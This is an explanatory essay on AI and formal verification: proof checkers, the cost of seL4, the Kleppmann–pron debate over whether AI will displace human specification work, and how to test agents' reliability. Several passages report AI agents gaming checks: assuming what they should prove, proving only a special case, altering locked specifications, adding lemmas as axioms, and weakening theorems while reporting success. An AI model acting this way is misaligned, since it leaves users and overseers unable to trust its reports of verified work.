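# Whether AI will use formal methods reliably without human experts, and why that limit is hard to predict

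## Formal methods and the work their experts do

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing software precisely and checking that it behaves as described. Most programmers test their work by running the program on some inputs and looking at the output. A test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. Researchers have proved the correctness of an operating system kernel, a C compiler and the software behind a set of cryptographic protocols. Amazon Web Services has used a formal language called TLA+ on its storage and database services since 2011, according to *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026). But in *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann calls formal methods uncommon even among engineers who write software for medical devices and aircraft.

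Requirements are what people need from the software, before anyone has written it formally. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do. The implementation is the program itself. Formal verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive search, that a program or design meets its specification. Validation means checking whether the specification matches what people meant. Proof alone cannot settle this, because what people meant is not itself a formal statement.

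### A sorting routine

A programmer might specify a routine for sorting lists of numbers into ascending order with the single condition that, for every list l, no item in sort(l) is greater than the item after it. A routine that ignores its input and returns the empty list meets this specification, because the empty list has no items to be out of order. A proof checker will accept a one-line proof that it does, even though the routine is useless. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, has a version for arrays, in which a loop overwrites the first item with 1, the second with 2 and so on, leaving the array in order but destroying the original data.

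The usual fix is to add a second clause requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. *Case Study*, part of the tutorial for the proof-oriented programming language F-star, begins with a deliberately weak wording of this clause that would let a sort keep only one of several identical items, so the list 3, 1, 3 could come back as 1, 3. *Theory Sort*, a formal text for the proof assistant Isabelle, rules this out by requiring the output to be in order and to be a permutation of the input, meaning the same items, each the same number of times, in any arrangement.

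The programmer now needs a routine and a proof of both clauses. Insertion sort is a simple candidate. Its helper, insert(a, l), walks along a list l that is already in order and puts a in front of the first item that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. To sort a list with first item h and remainder t, the routine sorts t and inserts h into the result:

```
sort(empty)             = empty
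sort(h followed by t)   = insert(h, sort(t))
```

The helper neither drops nor copies items, so insert(a, l) contains exactly a and the items of l. The permutation clause then follows by induction. It holds for the empty list, which sorts to itself. If it holds for a list t, then sort(t) has the same items as t, and inserting a new item h adds only h, so the clause also holds for t with h in front.

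The ordering clause needs a lemma, a smaller theorem used to prove the main one: if l is in order, so is insert(a, l). The lemma is also proved by induction. Inserting into the empty list gives a one-item list, which is in order. Otherwise, let h be the first item of l and t the rest. If a ≤ h, the result is a, then h, then t, which is in order. If a > h, the result is h followed by insert(a, t). By assumption insert(a, t) is in order, so we only need to show that h is no greater than its first item. That item is either a, which is greater than h, or the first item of t, which is at least h because l was in order. Given the lemma, a short induction shows that sort(l) is always in order. A Princeton teaching text, *Insertion Sort*, sets these steps as exercises and describes the lemma as "a bit tricky" and the step after it as easy.

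### How a proof checker works

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person writes definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Much of a proof consists of tactics, which are commands such as "use induction on l" or "simplify" that run small programs to work out the detailed steps. In Lean, every tactic has to produce a proof term, a complete record of the argument in a small core language. The kernel, Lean's proof checker, tests each step of that record against the rules of the logic. For example, it accepts a step that infers B from A and "if A then B" only if it has proofs of both. If a bug in a tactic produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects it. Because the kernel only checks proofs, Lean's reference manual notes, such bugs do not threaten the soundness of the system.

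Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion. To believe a proof, a person needs to trust only a small checker, however complicated the system that found the proof. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's checker, adds that this kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own versions and check the same proofs independently.

A proof is checked the same way whoever wrote it and however long it is. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the help of an AI model. A day later, after several independent checkers had accepted it, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also had to establish that it proved the right theorem. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched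 the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. To know that this statement was correct, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted it.

The manual makes the same distinction, telling Lean users to ask separately whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem means. It also advises them to list the axioms, the statements that a proof takes for granted. In September the security firm Trail of Bits used a bug outside the kernel to make a bogus proof look checked, but an extra axiom in that list exposed it (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). For proofs from untrusted authors, including AI systems, the manual recommends a stricter procedure with outside checkers. That procedure still assumes that the theorem was stated correctly.

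### Automated verifiers and model checkers

The user of a proof assistant directs the argument. Automated verifiers take over much of that work. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers write conditions alongside the code. For example, the University of Maryland course notes *Sorting* include a function that joins two lists, with an "ensures" clause requiring the result to be as long as the two lists combined. The verifier turns the code and the clause into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, which often succeeds without help. When the solver fails, the programmer has to work out whether the program is wrong or the solver needs a hint, such as an intermediate fact or a condition that holds on every pass through a loop. Verus does the same for Rust programs.

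A model checker searches the states of a finite model of a system for violations of a property, rather than constructing a proof. An engineer who uses TLA+ describes a system, typically a design for several cooperating computers, with a condition Init on its starting states and a relation Next that gives the steps it can take. The formula `Init ∧ □[Next]_v` means that the system starts in a state that satisfies Init and always (the box) either takes a Next step or leaves its variables v unchanged. The model checker TLC then visits every state that a finite version of the system can reach and tests a property in each, for instance that no two clients hold the same lock. If the property fails, TLC prints the steps that led to the failure.

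The engineer does not have to write a proof, but the answer covers only the finite version, perhaps three servers and two clients. It also covers only the design, so programmers can still make mistakes when turning a sound design into code. Proof assistants can handle systems with infinitely many states, but the drawback, according to Heiser's lecture slides *Verification and seL4* (2019), is that they are "very labour-intensive".

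### The chain of work

Proving comes late in the making of a program. Suppose that a clinic is thinking about software to order its waiting list. The work runs in this order:

| Task | At the clinic | What a machine can check |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to build | Decide that the clinic needs a waiting-list program more than, say, another nurse | Nothing that settles the choice |
| Gather requirements | Learn from the staff that urgent patients go first, and equally urgent ones in order of arrival | Nothing, until someone writes the requirements down precisely |
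| Write the specification | State that the output is in order of urgency, is a permutation of the input and keeps ties in their original order | Grammar, some contradictions, and what follows from the clauses |
| Write the program | Code the sorting routine | That it compiles and passes the tests people wrote |
| Prove it | Show that the code meets every clause | Every step |
| Judge whether the result serves its purpose | Find out whether the patients who most needed care got it sooner | Whatever figures people have decided to collect |

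The clause about ties is easy to forget. A programmer who copied the two clauses of the sorting example would leave it out, and a fully verified routine could then shuffle equally urgent patients every morning. The proof checker would report no error, because the routine does meet its specification. A receptionist would probably notice within a week. Tools can help expose such gaps, for example by producing sample outputs, but somebody who knows the clinic has to recognise that a sample is wrong. Bisharat and colleagues describe the same hazard in TLA+, where a specification that omits a fairness condition (a guarantee that a waiting process eventually gets its turn) may compile but fail to capture the intended behaviour.

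### What the experts cost

The standard example of how much work formal verification can take is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, and that its proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Kleppmann calculates that this comes to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for each line of code.

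His figures agree with the team's paper, but each combines different things. Nine of the 20 person-years went into tools, libraries and other groundwork, and 11 into seL4 itself. The 200,000 lines include libraries and proofs that software generated. The proof also doesn't cover all of the code. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, lists 7,500 lines of C as verified and leaves out the 1,200 that start the kernel up. The team also assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. They expected the proof for another kernel of the same kind to take six person-years.

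Even at 11 person-years, the proof took more work than everything else. Design and programming together took 2.2 person-years. The abstract specification, which describes the effect of each call a program can make to the kernel, took about four person-months. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that during his years at Microsoft, proving software free of bugs cost ten times as much as building it and was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography.

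Most of the work on seL4 went into invariants, conditions that every operation of the kernel must preserve. A typical one is that in a list where each item links back to the item before it, every back link points to the right place. Any code that writes to memory might break this, not just the code that edits the list, so the team had to rule that out for the whole kernel. The team proved more than 150 invariants, many complex and most interrelated. Invariants accounted for 80% of the effort in the longer of the proof's two stages.

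The thinking behind the specification probably took more than four months. During the longer proof stage, the team made some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to a more detailed one below it, and about half of these changes involved bugs in the algorithms or the design. The people writing the proofs were partly still working out with the designers what the kernel should do. An AI system that did only the proving would have run into the same faults, and someone would have had to decide how to fix them.

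The proof also needs more work whenever the program changes. Klein and colleagues added one call that bundled several existing ones. It took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to fit into the proof. Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

Few people could do such work. Kleppmann says it requires PhD-level training and makes a "wild guess" that a few hundred people in the world know how to write proofs of this kind. The work was also slow, even for experienced people. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at Bonn, told Spektrum in *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes days or even weeks, even when all the definitions are already in place. Kleppmann argues that, for most software, the bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs that would have removed them, and users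 bore much of the cost of bugs anyway.

The seL4 team's labour produced a proof that the code agrees with the specification. Klein and colleagues grant that this does not show that the specification describes what users expect, although it gives readers something much shorter than the code to inspect. Kleppmann forecasts that AI will take over the proving and leave people to define the specification. People disagree about whether AI would take over only the proving or the other steps too, from choosing what to build to judging whether it was useful.

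## Kleppmann's forecast and the objection to it

Kleppmann published his forecast on his blog on 8 December 2025. On 16 December, evakhoury (2025) posted it on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, under the title *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, and it drew more than 400 comments. The most far-reaching objection came from a commenter called "pron", who by his own account has done formal verification for many years. He argued that an AI able to write verification proofs on its own could also do the work that Kleppmann leaves to people.

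### The forecast, step by step

The forecast starts from cost. When Kleppmann wrote, language models were getting good at writing proof scripts, but a specialist still had to guide them. He expects full automation "in the next few years". He gives no measure of how fast the models were improving, so this step is an extrapolation from recent experience. The thread contains an example of that experience. The commenter infruset wrote that proof work that took six months during a PhD now took between a few hours and a few days, thanks to models only weeks old. Infruset still had to read the definitions and theorem statements, which is the division of labour that Kleppmann predicts.

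Cheaper proofs would change the balance of costs that has kept verification rare. In symbols, a developer has a financial reason to verify a program when

`B > S + P`

where B is the expected cost of the bugs that verification would remove, S the cost of writing the specification and P the cost of the proof. For seL4, P was about 33 times as large as S. If AI brought P close to zero, verification would pay for any program whose bugs cost more than its specification. In practice the change would be smaller, because developers may ignore the part of B that falls on users. S would probably rise as well, since people would still have to make the kind of repairs to the specification that the seL4 team made during the proof.

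AI-written code adds to the demand for proofs. Kleppmann points out in the newsletter that a programmer who carefully reviews such code by hand saves little time overall, and he would rather receive a proof along with the code. The programmer would then read the specification instead of the program, which helps only if the specification is easier to read. In the Hacker News thread *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, the commenter bkettle thought it was easier for cryptography and compilers, where programmers use intricate tricks to compute something simple, but doubted this for most everyday software. marcosdumay replied that even a basic web application should obey some short rules, such as never letting anonymous visitors change data except through the form that creates an account. A proof of that rule would be useful, but someone would still have to test or review the rest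 of the application.

Language models often state falsehoods confidently, but Kleppmann thinks this does little harm in proof writing, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. The agent may never find a valid proof, though. skissane raised this case, in which the programmer needs a human expert after all. GTP added that the expert might find it easier to start over than to work with code they had not written. Whether people can do without experts therefore depends on how often agents fail to find a valid proof, which the checker does not affect.

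Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification, since someone has to know whether the proved properties are the ones that mattered. He says that reading and writing specifications "still requires expertise and careful thought", but that writing one takes far less work than writing a proof by hand. He adds that AI agents could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and he calls the risk of losing subtleties manageable. MobiusHorizons was less confident and predicted that a person would glance over an AI's specification, approve it, and then have second thoughts on seeing how the program behaves. In reply, svat suggested that the AI could ask about one unspecified case after another until the person had answered enough. At the clinic, the AI might ask about the order of equally urgent patients, if it identified ties as an unspecified case.

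If all of this holds, programmers will state the properties they want and never look at the code, just as they never look at the machine code a compiler produces. Kleppmann suspects that the main obstacle will then be cultural, because people will take time to realise that formal methods have become practical. He assumes that people will still write the specifications and choose what to build, but he doesn't argue that AI couldn't do this work. pron attacked that assumption.

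### The objection

The comment that pron posted on 16 December amounts to this argument:

1. Proving a substantial program correct is one of the hardest tasks in software development.
2. An AI that can do the hardest tasks can also do the easier ones.
3. Gathering requirements, writing the specification and deciding what software people need are easier.
4. So an AI that can prove substantial programs correct can do all of these as well.

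Such an AI, he continues, would come up with the idea for a program, write it and decide how far to verify it. Formal verification "as a human activity" would end, and so would programming. He supports the first premise by remarking that people find it far easier to build a proof assistant than to verify a substantial program with one. This is plausible at least for the small proof checker at a proof assistant's core.

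pron's step from AI ability to extinction also assumes that people would hand over whatever an AI could do better. A clinic might want to choose its own software even if an AI would choose well, because its staff have to use it. But the staff could make that choice without any training in formal languages, so the objection threatens Kleppmann's claim that specifications will continue to require expertise even without the extra assumption.

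The comment links to an earlier one by pron, in a thread on Stephen Ramsay's essay *If you're going to vibe code, why not do it in C?* Vibe coding means having an AI write software from instructions in ordinary language, often without reading the result. Pron set out a dilemma. If an AI can reliably produce good software, it can probably work out the requirements too, and nobody needs to vibe code. If it cannot work out the requirements, it probably cannot produce good software either. The second claim is the contrapositive of the first, so both exclude the same case, an AI that can write good software but cannot work out the requirements. Anyone who thinks such an AI is likely will reject both claims.

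### The strong claim and the agnostic one

The comments contain two claims that need separate answers. According to the strong claim, the abilities arrive together, so an AI that can prove large programs correct will almost certainly be able to work out what people need. According to the agnostic claim, nobody has a reason to assume that AI will have the first ability and lack the second. There are four possibilities:

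| Can AI prove large programs correct? | Can AI work out what the software should do? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Kleppmann's forecast: people write or check specifications and AI does the rest |
| Yes | Yes | pron's forecast: verification ends as a human activity |
| No | Yes | AI gathers the requirements and experts still write the proofs |
| No | No | Experts still do both |

The strong claim rules out the first row. The agnostic claim is only that no one has a good reason to consider the first row more likely than the others, so it leaves every row possible.

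In his comment of 16 December, pron mixed the two claims. He began by saying he saw no reason to believe AI would fail at the easier work, but ended by flatly predicting that AI will do it. When the commenter thatoneengineer disagreed, pron returned to the agnostic claim. He said he too wanted agents that could prove software correct, but saw no reason to assume they would succeed at this and fail at the rest. In another reply that day, he acknowledged that AI might be able to do neither in the near future.

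He had defended himself in the same way in the vibe-coding thread, where whimsicalism suggested that progress might level off once AI turns English into code very well but does little else. pron replied that this was possible, but asked why progress might not instead produce an AI that is better at requirements than at code. By 29 December, in evakhoury's thread, he was no longer agnostic. He called it "strange to expect" that models would overtake the average verification specialist but not the average product manager, the person who decides what a software product should do.

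One AI system that reliably proved large programs correct but kept misjudging what users wanted would refute the strong claim. Merely describing such a system does not weaken the agnostic claim, because pron grants that people can imagine any combination of abilities. He compares the exercise to guessing which problems computers can solve efficiently before anyone had discovered complexity classes. To challenge the agnostic claim, a critic needs evidence about what makes a task easy or hard for AI.

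However, the agnostic claim also proves much less, because if nobody can say which abilities will come first, nobody can say that verification will go extinct. Not knowing the odds also doesn't make the rows of the table equally probable, although pron implies this when he writes that an AI able to prove software correct could "just as likely" do everything else. Weak evidence can be enough to favour one row.

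Kleppmann could also accept that AI will one day do everything, because his forecast covers only the foreseeable future. It comes true if AI learns to write proofs some years before it learns to work out what people need. During those years, programmers could get proofs easily but would still have to write or check specifications. To rule this out, pron would have to show that AI will gain the two abilities at nearly the same time, and none of his premises are about timing.

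On 17 December pron narrowed the disagreement by accepting that language models could already help people who know formal specifications write them from plain-language descriptions. He also accepted that models might prove small subroutines correct on their own, for a user who could at least read the theorem. He thought this would make verification easier but not necessarily more mainstream. He found it hard to imagine an AI that could verify medium-sized or large programs for a user who cannot read the theorems or the simplifying assumptions behind them, yet could not do everything else. The programmer in Kleppmann's forecast can read those theorems and assumptions. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI would remove the need only for experts who write proofs or also for those who can read a specification.

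### The replies

According to thatoneengineer, some kinds of work were clearly further from AI's reach than others. Coding agents could fix compile errors on their own, and sometimes failing tests, but a person had to step in when the program did the wrong thing or was poorly designed. Formal verification turns some of those faults into errors that a machine can detect, so an agent can work on them alone. Deciding what software people need is "much higher on the ladder". In thatoneengineer's view, people had enough experience of software work, with and without AI, to see that verification was a sensible next step rather than be "radically agnostic".

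This is a reason to expect the first row of the table, which is the kind of answer the agnostic claim requires. An agent that writes proofs can check whether each attempt is correct, whereas one that proposes a waiting-list program has to wait until people at the clinic have used it. But thatoneengineer was describing the agents of late 2025, and better feedback on code does not show that agents can find long proofs. It is also unclear what the rungs of the ladder measure. Proving belongs near the top, as pron says, if they measure difficulty for people, but near the bottom if they measure how hard it is for a machine to detect a mistake. The ladder supports Kleppmann only in the second sense, and only if AI improves fastest where machines can detect mistakes.

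This could happen through training. Davidzheng remarked elsewhere in the thread that if checking makes agents much more useful, developers can use the difference as a training signal. A model attempts many proofs, the checker accepts some of them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the accepted ones, without a person grading anything. Davidzheng concluded only that agents would not stay at their current level for long, but this training improves some abilities more than others. A checker could grade thousands of proofs about the clinic's sorting routine and never penalise a model for omitting the clause about ties.

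The training signal is thus a reason to expect faster progress in proving than in finding out what people want, but it does not show how far that progress will go. In the same discussion, pron cited the point from complexity theory that an answer can be easy to check and still hard to find, and added that even unlimited testing may not be enough on a hard task. Practice at proofs might also improve a model's general reasoning, which could improve its work on requirements too.

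The commenter jameslk thought that Kleppmann had misread the history. Difficulty was only one reason programmers avoided proofs. They also abandoned long specifications when they stopped planning whole projects in advance and began to build software in short rounds, adjusting it as they learned what users wanted. Before that, the people who wrote specifications had often misunderstood the users, or the users had not known what they wanted.

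A story from the commenter mrweasel in the vibe-coding thread fits this account. A client's lead developer wrote very detailed tasks, and the programmers eventually built exactly what the tasks described, with tests to show it. The client complained that this was not what they had asked for, but could not say where the programmers had misunderstood the task.

If jameslk is right, cheap proofs alone will not make verification mainstream, which counts against Kleppmann's forecast. It also counts against pron's view, because working out requirements no longer looks like one of the easier tasks. But jameslk offers no evidence for the history in the comment, and the cost of proofs may have mattered alongside the uncertainty about users. dbdr replied that if a team needs a year to get from a specification to a proved program, a misunderstanding about the requirements breaks the whole process. If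 it needs only a day or a week, users can try the program, and the team can correct the specification and prove the new version. Fast proofs would therefore suit the short rounds of work that jameslk describes. But the correction would still come from the users, who could have tried an unproved version just as well.

Another exchange ended similarly. QuadrupleA listed six everyday problems that verification does not really address, including confusing interfaces, changes in other people's software and customers who aren't clear about what they want. ScottBurson replied that verification could help massively with all of them except user interfaces and requirements, which "will always be hard".

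DoctorOetker replied that formal verification would survive because finding a proof is harder than checking one. Once a machine had found a proof, it could share it so that others didn't have to search for it, and DoctorOetker expected proofs to become a common language among computers. This is a good reason to expect machines to keep using proofs, but it doesn't contradict pron, who had predicted only that people would stop producing them. He answered that AI agents would probably use formal verification if they found it helpful, without needing a person to be involved.

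### Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI

Some people with long experience disagree that specifications and requirements are easier than proofs. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, calls requirements engineering "one of the toughest disciplines of software engineering" and treats writing prompts for an AI as a form of it. Much like Kleppmann, he proposes combining AI with formal specification and proof. In evakhoury's thread, AgentOrange1234, who reported decades of proof work in universities and industry, called specification "really hard" and said that a language model cannot do it for you. The commenter had spent that day writing a simple audio program with ChatGPT and had learned a great deal about sound from it, but found working with it towards real specifications of interesting properties incredibly tedious. This is one person's experience with a 2025 model.

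The objection can also be made with the ranking reversed, so that requirements are the hardest task for AI and proofs are easier. The commenter socketcluster described specifications that run to a hundred pages, still leave gaps and change in the middle of the project. Turning them into a consistent formal specification, the commenter argued, would take some kind of superintelligence, which would write correct code at the first attempt and make human verification pointless. But if requirements are harder for AI than proofs, AI will handle proofs first, which leaves room for the period that Kleppmann predicts.

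These rankings all describe what people find hard, and the objection's second premise holds only if tasks are hard for AI in roughly the same order. Proving is hard for people because it takes rare training and many exact steps. A receptionist can easily say that equally urgent patients should go in order of arrival, but only because the receptionist has spent time at the clinic. An AI might be able to search through millions of proof steps and still have no information about the clinic except what somebody has typed in. Perhaps people could supply the rest. In the vibe-coding thread, anon84873628 expected AI to become good at requirements once companies fed it their sales calls, user forums and market reports. Whether that would work for the clinic depends on how much of the receptionist's knowledge has been written down.

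In the same thread, pron also said he thought language models were better at general prose and advice than at code, and better at knowing what people generally want than at logic puzzles with many steps. If he is right, AI is already better at the tasks Kleppmann leaves to people than at proofs, and it should still be good at those tasks by the time it has mastered proofs. This does not necessarily follow, because knowing what people generally want is different from knowing what one clinic wants, and a model can be better at requirements than at proofs without being good enough at either. Training with a proof checker could also reverse the order, if models improve quickly at proofs but slowly or not at all at requirements.

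## What would count as working without an expert

Kleppmann forecast that AI would be able to write proofs without a specialist's guidance. Checking this requires first deciding what counts as guidance. An expert could truthfully report that AI wrote every line of a proof, even if the expert had chosen the tool, explained the approach and thrown away two failed versions.

### Where expertise enters unnoticed

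Experts contribute much of their help before the agent starts, beginning with the choice of tool. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents to turn pen-and-paper proofs about numerical algorithms into Lean. For one family of equation solvers, Anthropic's model Claude proved 8 of 11 lemmas and theorems in three hours but could not prove the other three because Lean's library lacked the necessary theory. The team passed the project to Aristotle, an AI system specialised in mathematical proof, which finished them in six hours. A newcomer might not have known that the library had a gap or that another tool could fill it.

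Someone also has to set the level of abstraction by deciding which concepts the formal description will use and how much detail it will include. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes formalising thirty pages of cryptographic arguments. Claude could not find a workable definition of an "interactive protocol", so Dalal's team designed the abstractions by hand and let the model fill them in.

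Prompts can also contain expert knowledge. Experts wrote the prompts for SysMoBench, a benchmark for TLA+ specifications. Tekriwal and colleagues found that without explicit warnings Claude tried only to make the files compile, sometimes by assuming what it should have proved. They therefore included in their prompt the rule "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem", where `sorry` is Lean's marker for a missing proof. Even so, OpenAI's coding agent Codex at first proved only the one-dimensional case of a theorem about several variables, and the team had to remind it of the rule.

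*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a prompt can matter. One model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was given 40 tasks in which it had to convince a verifier program over several rounds of messages. It passed 9 without advice and 9 with a general hint about the method. It passed 14 with practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final answer, and 22 with an expert's strategy for the particular problem. Experts in real projects may be less helpful, because the expert prompts also revealed how each problem was built. The tasks also did not involve verifying software.

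An expert can also put knowledge into the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code around the model. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude to verify 37 algorithms. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up as many points of a network as possible, the human only chose the problem and monitored progress. But the agent followed a ten-step procedure and could draw on about 25 proof techniques that the team had collected. It also had a detailed Isabelle proof of the same algorithm by other researchers.

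During the work, experts may supply lemmas or decide when to stop. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) set out to write only the specifications of a small logic solver and leave the code and proofs to an agent. The main specification was simple, but its proof needed an invariant about 50 lines long, which he wrote and at first got wrong. When a proof took a long time, he could not tell whether the agent was lost or the proof was badly organised, even though he has a PhD in the field.

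Finally, someone has to notice when a successful check means nothing. The consultant Hillel Wayne found an example in an AI-written specification, which he discusses in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026). It defined a rule for importing data:

`canImport = unsigned data allowed OR data signed`

One of the properties to check was that if neither condition holds, canImport is false. This follows from the definition, so the check could never find a fault in the system's design. Wayne sees such properties in almost every AI-written specification. An article from SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, describes a less obvious case. Claude wrote a TLA+ model of the program etcd that passed the model checker, but the team recognised that the model described a well-known research paper and included little about etcd itself.

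### Three grades of independence

A test has to say which of these inputs it allows. Three grades cover the main cases:

| Grade | What the expert does | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Guided | Steers the agent at any stage, for example with lemmas or a new strategy | An expert throughout |
| Reviewed | Reads the specification and approves it or explains what is wrong | An expert for the specification only |
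| Expert-free | Nothing, once someone has chosen the task | The ability to describe the need in ordinary language |

Reviewed work would satisfy Kleppmann's forecast, but pron's prediction requires work done without an expert. An agent can use a scaffold that contains its builders' expertise and still meet that requirement, provided they finished the scaffold before anyone chose the task and anyone can use it. A programmer similarly relies on a compiler without needing a compiler expert. If the builders add a technique because the agent is stuck, they are guiding it. Wesselink and colleagues report that several of their algorithms stalled for weeks until they added new diagnostic tools, so those proofs were guided even if the agent wrote all of them.

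In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) makes the boldest claim of working without an expert. His automated workflow studies existing code, writes specifications and proves theorems with "near-zero human involvement". It produced over 1,200 checked theorems on three codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems is weak evidence that the workflow works, since some may be as empty as Wayne's example and only someone who reads Lean can tell. The bugs are better evidence because a developer can confirm them without reading the proof.

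Most practitioners describe work in which a person guides the AI. In *AI-Assisted Formal Methods*, an engineer who had already written over two dozen TLA+ specifications reports that tasks that once took days now seemed to take an afternoon. With Claude Opus 4.5, a specification for renaming an item in several databases at once took about an hour. The AI handled the syntax and explained most counterexamples, but the engineer wrote the problem statement, defined the invariants and decided what to fix. Another engineer, who uses such tools once or twice a year, finds that AI gives useful results only to people who are already moderately competent, and that this competence fades without practice. The two accounts are compatible because the first engineer already had the competence that the second considers necessary.

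Wayne has also noticed that he can usually get more interesting specifications from a model than most of his clients can. He asks whether AI cuts the practice a beginner needs from 80 hours to 20, or only to 75. Even with his experience and explicit instructions, he and a client could not get Claude to write a good property about what a system must eventually do.

Some experts have moved closer to reviewed work. In Galois' 2025 *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Mike Dodds described himself as the agent's "project manager". Claude occasionally made conceptual mistakes that Lean did not detect, and untangling them took so long that he thought the project probably went slower than it would have by hand. Dalal, who used later models, reports that Claude wrote the proofs largely on its own. The whole project took one to two times as long as writing the paper, instead of the usual ten times.

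Most of Dalal's time went into definitions and theorem statements, in which Claude sometimes swapped the order of "for every" and "there is". At the clinic, this would turn "every patient has a doctor" into "one doctor has every patient". A reviewer who can't spot the difference adds little protection. The Isabelle project in *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) also needed an expert reader. An agent's draft cost $70 and took a day of human review, while an expert took about five days to write a version by hand. The agent's simulated peer reviews missed many flaws that the expert then found. But the expert learned from the draft that the handwritten version had to state a further property.

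In reviewed work, the specification must also stay the same after approval. Spiwack caught his agent altering specifications and assuming lemmas as axioms. Dalal never caught Claude taking such shortcuts, perhaps because his instructions prohibited unrequested changes to definitions and theorem statements. Wesselink and colleagues enforce such limits with their software, which locks the approved specification and every definition it uses, so a later change needs a person's consent.

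No 2026 study appears to have compared novices with experts at verifying software with AI. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In it, seven people with varying experience formalised mathematical proofs in Lean. Access to AI raised the probability of a correct result by 0.30, but the participant who relied on it most had limited experience and solved only one of six problems. One person's result cannot show how novices in general would perform, and the study predates the widespread use of coding agents.

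Two studies of students had no expert group. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven students with six weeks of Dafny experience succeeded on 85.7% of tasks with an AI tool. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025) gave 14 students GPT-4.1, now an old model, which raised their average grade from 9.36 to 17.39 out of 20. The gain was 9.6 points when students were given a specification and 6.4 when they had to write it themselves.

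### What "reliably" means

A claim of reliability needs a success rate and a set of tasks, which is why researchers quote time horizons at 50% or 80% success. It also needs a rule for counting attempts. Suppose that a proof consists of 200 lemmas and an agent proves each with probability 0.95 per attempt. If failures are independent and the agent may try each lemma up to n times, it completes the proof with probability

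`(1 − 0.05^n)^200`

| Attempts allowed per lemma | Chance of proving one lemma | Chance of completing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.0035%, or about 1 in 28,500 |
| 2 | 99.75% | 61% |
| 3 | 99.9875% | 97.5% |

Retrying helps this much because the proof checker shows which attempts failed, but a specification has no such checker. If it has 20 clauses and the agent gets each right with probability 0.95, all of them are right with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. Writing three versions of each clause doesn't help unless someone can tell which is correct. A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong clauses raises that probability to 60%, and one who corrects nine in ten raises it to 90%.

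These figures assume that failures are independent. If instead one lemma in 100 is impossible for the agent, however often it tries, the chance of completing the proof is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. Wesselink and colleagues examined seven failures that remained after they had tried all their other techniques, and found that all seven statements were false, so more attempts would not have helped. In such cases the agent has to discover that the statement is false and change the plan. The team's tools help by searching for counterexamples on random inputs.

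Correlated errors can make a specification more likely to be entirely right. If one misunderstanding makes all 20 clauses wrong and they are all right without it, the chance of a correct specification is 95%, even though each clause is no more accurate than before. But review helps less when the reviewer tends to make the same errors as the writer. If a second AI misreads the clinic's request in the same way as the first, it approves the wrong clauses and the chance remains 36%.

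Success rates also don't distinguish between kinds of failure. A user can call an expert when an agent reports that it cannot finish, but has no reason to when the agent weakens the theorem and reports success. A trial should therefore publish the number of false successes separately.

### Three example forecasting questions

For each question, the answer is no if nobody publishes a suitable trial, with full logs, by the deadline.

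1. By the end of 2028, will an AI agent verify at least 90 of 100 programs when experts only review the specifications? People independent of the agent's developer choose open-source programs of 1,000 to 10,000 lines that have no published proof. Experts approve and lock each specification. The agent then has a week per program, without human help. A program counts if an outside checker accepts the proof, the specification is unchanged and the proof uses only standard axioms. If results are independent, an agent with a true success rate of 95% would pass about 99 times in 100, and one with a rate of 80% less than once.

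2. By the end of 2028, will programmers without formal-methods training do nearly as well as experts who use the same agent? At least 50 people in each group receive the same tasks in ordinary language and have to produce a specification and a verified program. Beforehand, an outside panel writes hidden examples of behaviour that the specification must allow or rule out. The answer is yes if the novices succeed on at least 80% of tasks and trail the experts by no more than five percentage points. Without the 80% threshold, two groups that failed equally often would produce a yes.

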